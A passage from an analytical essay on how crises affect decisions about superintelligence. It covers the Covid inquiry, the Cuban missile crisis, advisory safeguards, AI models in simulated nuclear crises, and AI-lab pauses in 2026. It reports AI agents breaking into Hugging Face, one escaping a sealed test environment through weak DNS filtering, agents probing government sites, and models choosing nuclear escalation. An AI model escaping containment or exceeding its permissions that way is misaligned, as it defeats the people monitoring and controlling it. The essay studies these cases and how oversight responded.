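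Modelling that the inquiry accepted suggests that locking down one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would otherwise have behaved. But governments were not alarmed enough in February, and by the time they felt real pressure to act quickly, most of their good options were gone.

#### The second wave

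By the autumn of 2020, officials had experience, more tests and better data, and scientists had long predicted a second wave. But many of the same failures recurred, which Hallett called inexcusable. Advisers had recommended new restrictions in September, but Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not announce England's second lockdown until 31 October, about six weeks later. Hallett blamed much of this delay on Johnson's repeated changes of mind. Officials found it hard to work out what policy he wanted.

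A lack of outside challenge doesn't explain the delay, because on 20 September Johnson met scientists who disagreed with the mainstream advice, including Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Challenge was harder inside his own office. Hallett described the culture there as toxic and chaotic, and people had told an internal review in May that junior women were ignored or talked over. Hallett accepted that everyone was under great stress, but also blamed the behaviour of senior figures, especially Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings.

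The four governments differed in how much they concentrated power. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* reports that a small group of ministers made the decisions in Scotland, while the whole cabinet took part in Wales. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown, although threat rigidity predicts worse decisions from the smaller group. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week "firebreak". A comparison of two governments can't establish whether centralisation helps, but it does show that broad participation did not ensure speed.

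All four governments learned late and incompletely. In 2021, they planned their exit from lockdown more carefully and delayed relaxing the rules while people were being vaccinated. Advisers had repeatedly named a variant that could escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, but the governments had no detailed plan for one when Omicron appeared. More than 30,000 people died with Covid-19 in the United Kingdom between November 2021 and June 2022. The toll would have been far higher if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

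#### Advice and dissent

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gave the government its advice as a consensus, in minutes that left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in one of its subgroups, thought this might have given an impression of groupthink and offered ministers too few options. Van-Tam replied that a prime minister who received several conflicting opinions would ask which scientist to believe, and then depend on one person's view.

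Hallett concluded that the consensus method had worked on balance. Medley estimated that reaching agreement took at most two days, and Hallett thought that recording every variant of opinion would have taken much longer than a fast-moving crisis allowed. But she wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and explain its main uncertainties. Her argument about speed would not justify leaving dissent out of a deliberation that lasted years.

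The scientists also heard little about what became of their advice. James Rubin, who co-chaired the group on behaviour, said it often seemed to vanish into a "black hole". Without feedback, even a group that meets for two years has little chance to learn which advice was useful.

The inquiry's reports may be biased by hindsight, like historians' accounts of other failures. Hindsight is less of a problem for the findings on preparation, because a plan that covered only influenza was too narrow whatever happened next.

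### Damage, neglect or motive

In the pandemic record, neglect is the best-documented effect of a threat that has not yet become acute. Britain had years to prepare, and then several months before the second wave, and used neither period well. This fits Kirschbaum's finding that most people's hormonal response to a stressor stops when it is repeated, although that is only a distant parallel to a government's attention.

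Years of threat could plausibly damage judgment, but this is harder to measure. The experiments on chronic stress are small. The advisers of 2020 were exhausted but still produced what Hallett considered high-quality advice. Political leaders made worse mistakes, but she attributed many of them to weak planning and poor leadership. Fatigue probably matters most where a few people do the work for years without replacements.

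Threat can also be the reason people deliberate at all. Fear after a shock brings attention and political support, and research on anxious voters suggests that it can make people rely less on old habits. But people are most willing to act soon after a shock, when they have had the least time to think, and the laws they pass then may last for decades. They could work more carefully in a calm period, but by then many of them will have turned to other problems.

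The months after the Cuban missile crisis show how much governments can agree on soon after a scare. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and both superpowers continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

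## What protects decisions made under pressure

In the first week of the missile crisis, Kennedy could choose who joined the discussion, when he would speak and how long it would last, even though he could do little about the missiles. Most proposed safeguards concern choices like these. Some bring out options and objections that a group would otherwise miss. Others make people think harder, keep them calmer or give them more time.

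### Leaders who withhold their preference

Advisers who don't know what the leader wants can't just agree with it, so they have to offer their own ideas. The laboratory evidence on directive leadership mostly supports this, but in a 1994 experiment that Esser reviews, groups took longer to decide when their leaders did not push a solution.

Advisers may also guess what a silent leader wants. Paul 't Hart thought Reagan's officials did this in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, complying in advance with wishes they attributed to the president. They secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

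A leader who holds back must still decide in the end, as Boris Johnson's changes of mind in the autumn of 2020 showed.

### Multiple advocacy

George wanted leaders to use the disagreements that governments already have. A foreign ministry, a defence ministry and a treasury have different priorities, so when they argue, they are likely to raise values that a frightened leader has overlooked. But a department can also win such an argument because it has more staff or better access to the leader.

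Multiple advocacy, which George proposed in 1972, is a way to make the contest fairer. The leader hears people argue openly for rival options, and a "custodian" manages the debate without taking sides. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens applied the idea to President Carter's administration, where the national security adviser would have been the custodian.

Suppose a council on superintelligence hears from a technology ministry with 200 analysts and a public-health agency with two. The custodian could lend the agency more analysts, find someone to argue for a moratorium that no department supports, and ask outsiders to check a risk estimate that came only from the ministry. If the departments settled their differences privately and made a unanimous recommendation, the custodian would tell the council what they had disagreed about.

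George thought the custodian should not also recommend policies or defend them in public, since an adviser who favours one policy can't easily run the debate fairly. But someone who only manages procedure may have too little influence to make powerful ministers cooperate. Robert Cutler, President Eisenhower's special assistant for national security, had a job much like the custodian's and probably had less influence than the job requires.

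The method also needs enough time for a real debate. In 1953, Eisenhower gave three teams several weeks to prepare, with each building the best case for a different strategy towards the Soviet Union before presenting it to him and his senior officials. John Burke and Fred Greenstein later compared Eisenhower's decision not to intervene in Vietnam in 1954 with Johnson's decision to escalate there in 1965, and judged that Eisenhower's advisers had debated more rigorously. But the two presidents faced different situations, and Burke and Greenstein knew how the war had ended.

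George himself observed that repeated reorganisations had improved American foreign policy only slightly and unevenly. He doubted that one arrangement would suit both the outgoing, improvising Franklin Roosevelt and the orderly, withdrawn Nixon. Some leaders also want reassurance from their advisers. Johnson was reportedly very uncomfortable if none of his advisers fully approved of a decision. Coolidge, by contrast, kept his friend Frank Stearns nearby for company but never consulted him on policy. A leader with such a friend may find it easier to let advisers disagree.

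### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is someone the leader asks to argue against a favoured plan. The role should make criticism easier, because colleagues have less reason to see it as disloyalty. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on this method and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation without formal criticism.

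The better decision may be less popular, however. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that used devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their groups' decisions more readily. Lower acceptance could be a serious drawback for an agreement on superintelligence.

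Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues doubted that role-play could replace sincere disagreement. In an experiment published in 2001, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the advocate believed the assigned argument. In another of their experiments, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held, which resembles bolstering. These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared having a devil's advocate with having no formal critic.

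George also doubted the value of devil's advocates, because of how the role had worked in Washington. George Ball, a senior official in Johnson's State Department, sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam. According to James Thomson, who served in the same administration, Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. This let them listen politely, feel they had heard the other side and carry on as before.

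A leader can appoint people who already disagree, but can't order people to disagree sincerely. Choosing people who don't find arguments stressful may help. In a 1985 experiment that Esser reviews, groups of highly dominant people reported less anxiety than other groups, voiced more disagreement, took longer and made better decisions.

### Accountability

People who expect to explain a decision to someone else may examine it more carefully. In a 1991 experiment, Marceline Kroon and her colleagues tested this by telling some groups that they would have to account for their decisions, either individually or together. These groups found it harder to agree than groups that did not have to account to anyone. Their members tried more often to influence the decision, shared influence more evenly and were less willing to take risks.

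In a second experiment a year later, Kroon's team found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women. Men who were held accountable kept questioning their aims and methods throughout the discussion, and were more convinced they could do better with more information. Women shared influence most evenly when they were not held accountable. Neither experiment explains this difference. Also, a less risky decision is not always a better one.

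In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask and want an accurate answer. It should also care about how people reached their decision rather than which decision they reached.

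A minister has more reason to examine every option if she must explain her reasoning to experts whose views she doesn't know. If she knows that parliament wants a ban on superintelligence, she can satisfy parliament by supporting one. If she has already announced her policy, she is likely to spend her effort defending it. The students whom Turner and colleagues threatened with embarrassment also had an audience, but it would see them as examples of failure.

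Judging people by results can also work if they receive enough feedback. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those judged on accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge. A council that decides only once about superintelligence could not learn from repeated results as these forecasters did.

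### Training and rehearsal

Stress inoculation training teaches people how stress affects them and how to control their reactions, then has them practise under increasing pressure. Teri Saunders and colleagues (1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants and found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress, with a correlation of about 0.30 between training and performance. James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas later found in an experiment that the benefit carried over to a new kind of stress and a new task.

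George recommended rehearsals for political leaders, because each new administration has to learn crisis management again. He also wanted doctors to advise leaders on sleep, overwork, and the use of sleeping pills and amphetamines during long crises. But a rehearsal can prepare people for the wrong danger. In 2016, British officials practised for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, but the pandemic they faced four years later was caused by a coronavirus.

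A checklist can help people remember what they already know. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) ran 17 operating-room teams through a total of 106 simulated emergencies. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with a checklist and 23% without one. Surgeons and anaesthetists can write such a list because they largely agree on how to treat a cardiac arrest. There is no agreed procedure for keeping superintelligence under control, so a checklist could cover how a council deliberates but not which option it should choose.

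### More time and second chances

Sometimes the simplest safeguard is to extend the deadline. Thomas Hensley and Glen Griffin studied Kent State University's decision to build a gymnasium annex on the site where national guardsmen had shot students in 1970. They suggested adding three signs of poor decision-making to Janis and Mann's list: failing to extend the deadline or keep in contact with opponents, and refusing to cooperate with mediators. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) likewise observes that in crisis bargaining, leaders often need to slow a problem down so that calmer people can prevail.

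More time is no help if the danger grows faster than people learn. A reversible decision may then be better than a postponed one, because it lets people act now and correct a mistake later. Suppose a decision has a probability p of being a mistake, and the mistake would cost L if nobody corrected it. If people have a chance d of discovering the mistake early, when it has cost only r, then:

expected loss = p × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

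An irreversible decision with a 20% chance of a mistake that would cause a loss of 100 has an expected loss of 20. If people have a 75% chance of catching the mistake after a loss of only 10, the expected loss falls to 6.5. But if they can discover the mistake and not undo the damage, the loss is still 100 and the expected loss is 20 again. A temporary licence to run a dangerous AI system would therefore be reversible only if people could still switch the system off.

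There is little direct evidence that people decide better when they can change their minds. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) found that photography students who could later exchange a print they had chosen liked it less than students whose choice was final. The experiment measured satisfaction, not the quality of the choice, but it suggests that people might be less loyal to an agreement they can reverse. The repeated renewal of emergency laws also shows that being able to reverse a decision doesn't ensure that anyone will.

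### Fast decisions with more alternatives

Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 study of American microcomputer firms suggests that a group in a hurry can still use these safeguards, even though most of them take time. The executives who made major decisions fastest used more information than the slower ones and considered more alternatives at once. Their firms also performed better.

The slower executives tended to examine one option at a time and look for another only when the first failed. Comparing several options together can be quicker because it exposes their weaknesses and leaves the group with another option ready if it abandons one. A council could compare a permanent ban, a ten-year moratorium and a jointly run project on the same few points without studying each in full.

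The fast teams also had a way to end disagreements. They tried to reach consensus, but if they couldn't, the chief executive and the most relevant manager decided. Slower teams could wait much longer for everyone to agree. In an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori that Esser describes, groups that needed unanimity made worse decisions than groups that used majority rule.

Eisenhardt studied only eight firms, however, and used the same firms to develop and illustrate her theory. A successful firm may also find decisions easier because it has more money and better staff. William Judge and Alex Miller (1991) studied biotechnology firms, hospitals and textile companies. In all three industries, organizations that considered several alternatives at once tended to decide faster, but faster decisions were associated with better performance only in biotechnology, where conditions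 changed quickly. Fast decisions in Eisenhardt's study also still took months, compared with a year or more for slow ones, so her results may not apply to a decision that people must make within hours.

### AI advice

AI is the newest possible safeguard. An AI model can list options and objections within minutes, and it has no career to put at risk by disagreeing with the leader. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI might do most for stability by exploring options for leaders rather than deciding for them. But most crisis experiments so far have tested what models choose on their own.

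#### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. Both models then chose their actions at the same time, and an action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to represent an accident, and notified only that model of the replacement. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

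| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had deadlines. Payne scored actions on a scale where 125 was a nuclear signal, 450 was the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 was full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's typical peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with deadlines. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the eleventh of 12 turns and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

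In these games, the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Because the rules rewarded escalation regardless of the harm to people in the two countries, winning does not measure decision quality. If the main aim is to avoid nuclear war, GPT-5.2 behaved better in the open-ended games, which it lost, than in the games with deadlines, in which it always used tactical nuclear weapons. It reached full nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident raised a less extreme choice to that level.

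The models escalated a great deal overall. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives that figure for nuclear threats, but Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Kennedy did concede, by privately giving up the missiles in Turkey, but the game gave models less reason to do so because it offered no separate bargain like his.

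The sample is too small to establish how deadlines affect each model. If deadlines had made no difference, Claude's eight wins and four losses would still have given it a perfect open-ended record by chance about 3% of the time. The chance of GPT-5.2 losing all its open-ended games is the same, but the two results are not independent because the models played each other in half of their games. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so the models may have reacted to other features of those scenarios. A better test would run each scenario with and without a deadline. Newer models have since replaced all three, as Payne expected.

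*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used a much larger sample, testing eight models on many versions of 151 expert-written scenarios and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models had to choose between restraint and threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, although some threatened to use it in more than 20%.

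This looks very different from Payne's games, but the tasks differ too. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no deadline and no winner, whereas Payne's models faced an opponent that could gain from their restraint. The benchmark's closest test of pressure added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. This significantly increased nuclear threats and use in three of the eight models, by between four and eight percentage points.

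The benchmark shows that the models' advice is unstable. When Jensen's team put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human results for comparison, so it can't show whether the advice is good.

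The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a strategy game. Their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese.

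The language a model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In a separate test, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same English prompt, with its side already winning, and changed only the language he told it to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 and the two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese in some situations, but five models launched in most runs whatever the language. Each percentage comes from only about 30 runs. Even so, governments on two sides of a crisis could consult the same model about the same facts and receive different advice because they speak different languages.

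#### People deciding with AI help

A model that would decide badly alone might still help a person decide well, so the more relevant experiments include people. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They gave 35 clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases came with no AI help, some with an AI summary of the patient's condition, and some with the summary followed by a recommendation. The researchers wrote the AI's output and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

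Clinicians were right about 56% of the time without help and about two-thirds of the time with both the summary and the recommendation. In the team's statistical model, having both multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.8. It did not slow clinicians down. The summary alone had no significant effect.

The recommendation may not have caused all the improvement. It appeared only at the end of each case, and most clinicians had already chosen their final answer by then. Both groups had seen the same kind of information at that point, but those early answers were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was coming and 55% when clinicians saw only the summary. The gap could be chance, or clinicians may have thought harder because they expected the AI to check their answer, as people do when they are accountable.

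Mastrianni and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on when to show AI advice. In one, people saw an AI's prediction before deciding, and those with less time were less likely to move away from a wrong prediction. In the other, people made their own decision first, and those with less time were less likely to change it after seeing the AI's advice. Time pressure seems to have made people stick with whatever came first. A leader who reads an AI's recommendation before an urgent meeting may therefore rely on it too much, and one who reads it afterwards may ignore it. No participant in either experiment was an expert in the task.

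### Tests with real stakes

Researchers have tested few of these safeguards in controlled studies where the decisions had real consequences. Governments have used impartial leadership and forms of multiple advocacy in real crises, but researchers can only compare the results afterwards. Eisenhardt's study of executives who risked real money has the same limitation. The evidence on devil's advocates and accountable groups comes mainly from experiments with invented problems. Chang's forecasters predicted real events but did not bear the consequences of a policy based on their predictions. The clinicians who used AI did not treat real patients, and the nuclear simulations had no human participants.

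*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) put a small amount of real money at stake, without time pressure. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with an AI model, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

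The best evidence from real decisions with lives at stake comes from surgery. In 2009, Atul Gawande, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals that had introduced a checklist requiring surgical teams to pause and confirm basic facts, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, although the study compared patients before and after the change and did not assign hospitals at random. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted surgical checklists. Nearly all the hospitals reported that their staff used the checklist, but these reports can't show whether teams stopped to talk or only ticked the boxes.

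## What the evidence predicts for deciding about superintelligence

No study has tested how well people decide about superintelligence while other dangers persist, so any prediction has to be inferred from other cases, such as students under stress, companies losing customers, and presidents in confrontations that lasted days or weeks. An inference deserves more trust when several kinds of evidence agree and the cases studied resemble the new one. High confidence here means that a prediction has at least a four in five chance of being right, moderate confidence about two in three, and low confidence only a little better than even. These figures are rough judgments, since nobody can calculate them from the data.

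### Four clocks

Nuclear alerts, engineered epidemics, AI incidents and races differ in how soon leaders must act and in whether they can get more time.

| Danger | Time for the first decision | What determines the deadline | Can leaders get more time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert | Minutes | The missiles' flight time | Only by accepting the risk that the warning is real |
| Engineered epidemic | Days or weeks | How fast the disease spreads | Yes, if they slow the spread early |
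| AI incident | Minutes or hours to contain it, days or weeks to explain it | How fast the system acts | Yes, once people have stopped the system |
| Perceived race | Months or years | What each side believes about its rival | Yes, if rivals agree to slow down or learn that they misjudged each other |

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. After officers check the warning and reach the president, perhaps ten minutes are left. Leaders will almost certainly consider very few options and either follow an existing plan or hold back, because nobody can invent and examine a new plan in ten minutes, whatever their state of mind. We can be only moderately confident that stress would also make them worse at checking the warning, because the main support is an unplanned finding from the puzzle experiment that stress did most harm when people ran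 out of time. Some people do check well. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more.

A nuclear alert leaves no time to decide about superintelligence, but AI could affect the alert. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that connecting AI to nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A president who had ten minutes and simply accepted an AI's recommendation would technically satisfy that rule. The experiments on AI advice suggest that time pressure would make a president more likely to do this.

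An epidemic gives officials longer to decide, but infections multiply while they wait. If infections double every four days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. The most likely failure is that officials act late, having sought too little information and planned for the wrong disease. This prediction deserves moderate confidence, because it rests mainly on one country's experience of Covid-19. An engineered pathogen might alarm officials sooner, but they would also have to find out who released it. Five people died after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, and the FBI did not close the case until 2010. Leaders would want to respond long before such an investigation ended. If they suspected that AI had helped the attackers, they might rewrite the rules on AI within days, as the British Parliament rewrote terrorism law in 1974.

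People can have as little time to respond to an AI incident as to a nuclear alert. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the rules that followed. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

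On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information in a sealed test environment contacted a public chatbot outside it. Its built-in search tool had not been enough, and it had failed to reach search engines directly. It then got through by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

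Staff can contain an incident quickly if they already know what to do, and pausing a training run is much easier to reverse than launching a missile. The work is more likely to suffer over the following days, when the company has to find the cause, look for similar faults and ask whether the project should continue. Moderate confidence in this prediction seems right. The closest evidence is that close-knit groups decided worse when they faced embarrassment, and a company investigating its own failure has good reason to fear embarrassment.

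A race has no fixed deadline. Each side infers one from what it believes about the other, and can be badly wrong, as American officials were about the first Soviet atomic bomb. Acute stress should matter less than in the other three cases, because the participants have months or years. The greater risk is that leaders will fail to survey their alternatives and objectives. They may assume that someone has to build superintelligence and argue only about who should do it, much as Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed that the missiles had to go. This prediction also deserves moderate confidence, because a leader who pushes a favoured option narrows discussion even when there is plenty of time. Confidence about which policy leaders will choose should be low, because threat rigidity and prospect theory make different predictions, and the choice may depend on whether leaders feel they are losing money,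 status or control.

The race could also speed up because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report by the AI developer Anthropic, warned that this could arrive before most institutions are ready. If each side believed the other was about to achieve it, the years-long race could turn into a crisis lasting only days.

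### How many decisions would people make in a crisis?

The total harm depends on how often crises interrupt a deliberation, and on how many decisions they bring with them. Suppose that a 30-day crisis occurs on average once every two years, at random. About 4% of days are then crisis days (30 out of 730). The chance of at least one crisis in ten years is:

1 − exp(−0.5 × 10) = 99.3%

A council that deliberates for a decade should therefore expect to meet a crisis, even though it will spend 96% of its time outside one. If it makes two major decisions a year and spreads them evenly, about 4% of them will also fall in a crisis. But crises may force people to decide things that they would otherwise have left alone. If there are c crises a year, each crisis forces n major decisions, and calm periods bring m a year, then:

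share of decisions made in crisis = cn / (cn + m)

With c = 0.5, n = 3 and m = 2, the share is 1.5/3.5, or about 43%. Over ten years, the council makes 20 major decisions in calm periods and 15 in crises.

| Major decisions that each crisis forces | Share of all major decisions made in crisis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 6 | 60% |

The formula does not include the length of a crisis. If every crisis lasted 15 days instead of 30, the share of crisis days would halve, but the council would still make 43% of its decisions in a crisis and would have less time for each. Postponing decisions helps much more. If the council could put off two of the three decisions in each crisis until the crisis had passed, the share of decisions made in a crisis would fall to 5 out of 35, or 14%.

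Suppose that the council makes a mistake in 20% of calm decisions and 30% of crisis decisions. It would then average 8.5 mistakes in ten years, compared with 7 if it made all 35 decisions calmly. Postponing two-thirds of the crisis decisions would reduce the average to 7.5. Since 7 of the 8.5 mistakes would happen even without crises, improving the council's ordinary procedure could prevent more mistakes than abolishing crises would. But the average doesn't show how serious each mistake is. The decision to build superintelligence may be the one that a crisis is most likely to force, for instance after a rival's breakthrough, and it may be impossible to reverse.

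These predictions all depend on whether crises trigger decisions, and researchers have not measured how often they do. Historians remember crises that led to new laws or wars better than those that changed nothing, so famous cases probably make crises seem to trigger decisions more often than they do.

### The timetables of 2026

The weeks after OpenAI's September incident suggest that assuming three decisions per crisis is not excessive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, when training resumed. The company announced the pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites that summer. It decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had escaped. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont,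 2026) reported that on 28 September the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

That makes five decisions in 11 days, counting the decision to resume. The incident may not have caused all of them, because OpenAI was already reviewing its safety practices and would have had to decide about GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. Governments and other companies were making decisions at the same time. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company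 boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says its terms amounted to pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves.

#### Eleven days

OpenAI used its eleven-day pause to block the escape route at two independent layers of its defences and to cut off internet access during frontier training. But on 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The pause was long enough to repair a known fault but probably too short to find the others, and far too short for anyone to reconsider whether the company should be building such systems.

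OpenAI set the deadline itself. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and its expectation that it would have to pause again. A company that sets its own deadline can extend it, but it also decides how much confidence is enough while its rivals keep working.

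On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. After OpenAI's pause in August, two journalists wrote that it had been the one to "blink first", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. People who describe a pause as blinking are treating it as a defeat, and prospect theory suggests that leaders could take risks to avoid a defeat.

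#### Sixty to ninety days

Anthropic had changed its position by the autumn. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company that had trained a more capable model could not use it to help develop the next one.

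Two or three months would allow much careful work on a single model. Eisenhower's teams prepared their rival strategies in several weeks. But the wait would restrict only one use of the new model and would not require anyone to spend the time deliberating. A government can easily waste a few quiet months, as Britain's did in the summer of 2020.

The wait would also delay superintelligence less than it seems to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated its effect on how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce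 the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. The result comes from one simulation of a process that has not happened yet, so the exact figures mean little, but the explanation holds wherever the older AI model is nearly as useful.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, giving it one day more than the Cuban missile crisis lasted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen it. No law yet requires other companies to wait, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

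Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the delay. In that time, it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the number doesn't show how serious the issues were. The delay counts against the idea that organisations slow down only after a shock, although the summer's incidents must have influenced Anthropic's thinking.

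#### A year

On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year. He also wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

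A year is long enough for governments to consult experts, compare proposals and write down principles they mostly share. Verification usually takes longer. Five years of talks on a nuclear test ban, for example, did not settle how inspections would work. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as very slow. AI will change while governments negotiate. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that pace continued, AI would progress about as much during a year of talks as it would in two years without that help.

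Guterres can't make governments meet a deadline he proposes. Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) notes that his term is nearly over, so his successor will have to hold them to it. Such a deadline is much weaker than the one set by a missile's flight time, and governments are more likely to let it slip, which Janis and Mann's model would class as procrastination, than to panic about it.

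### Must existential security come first?

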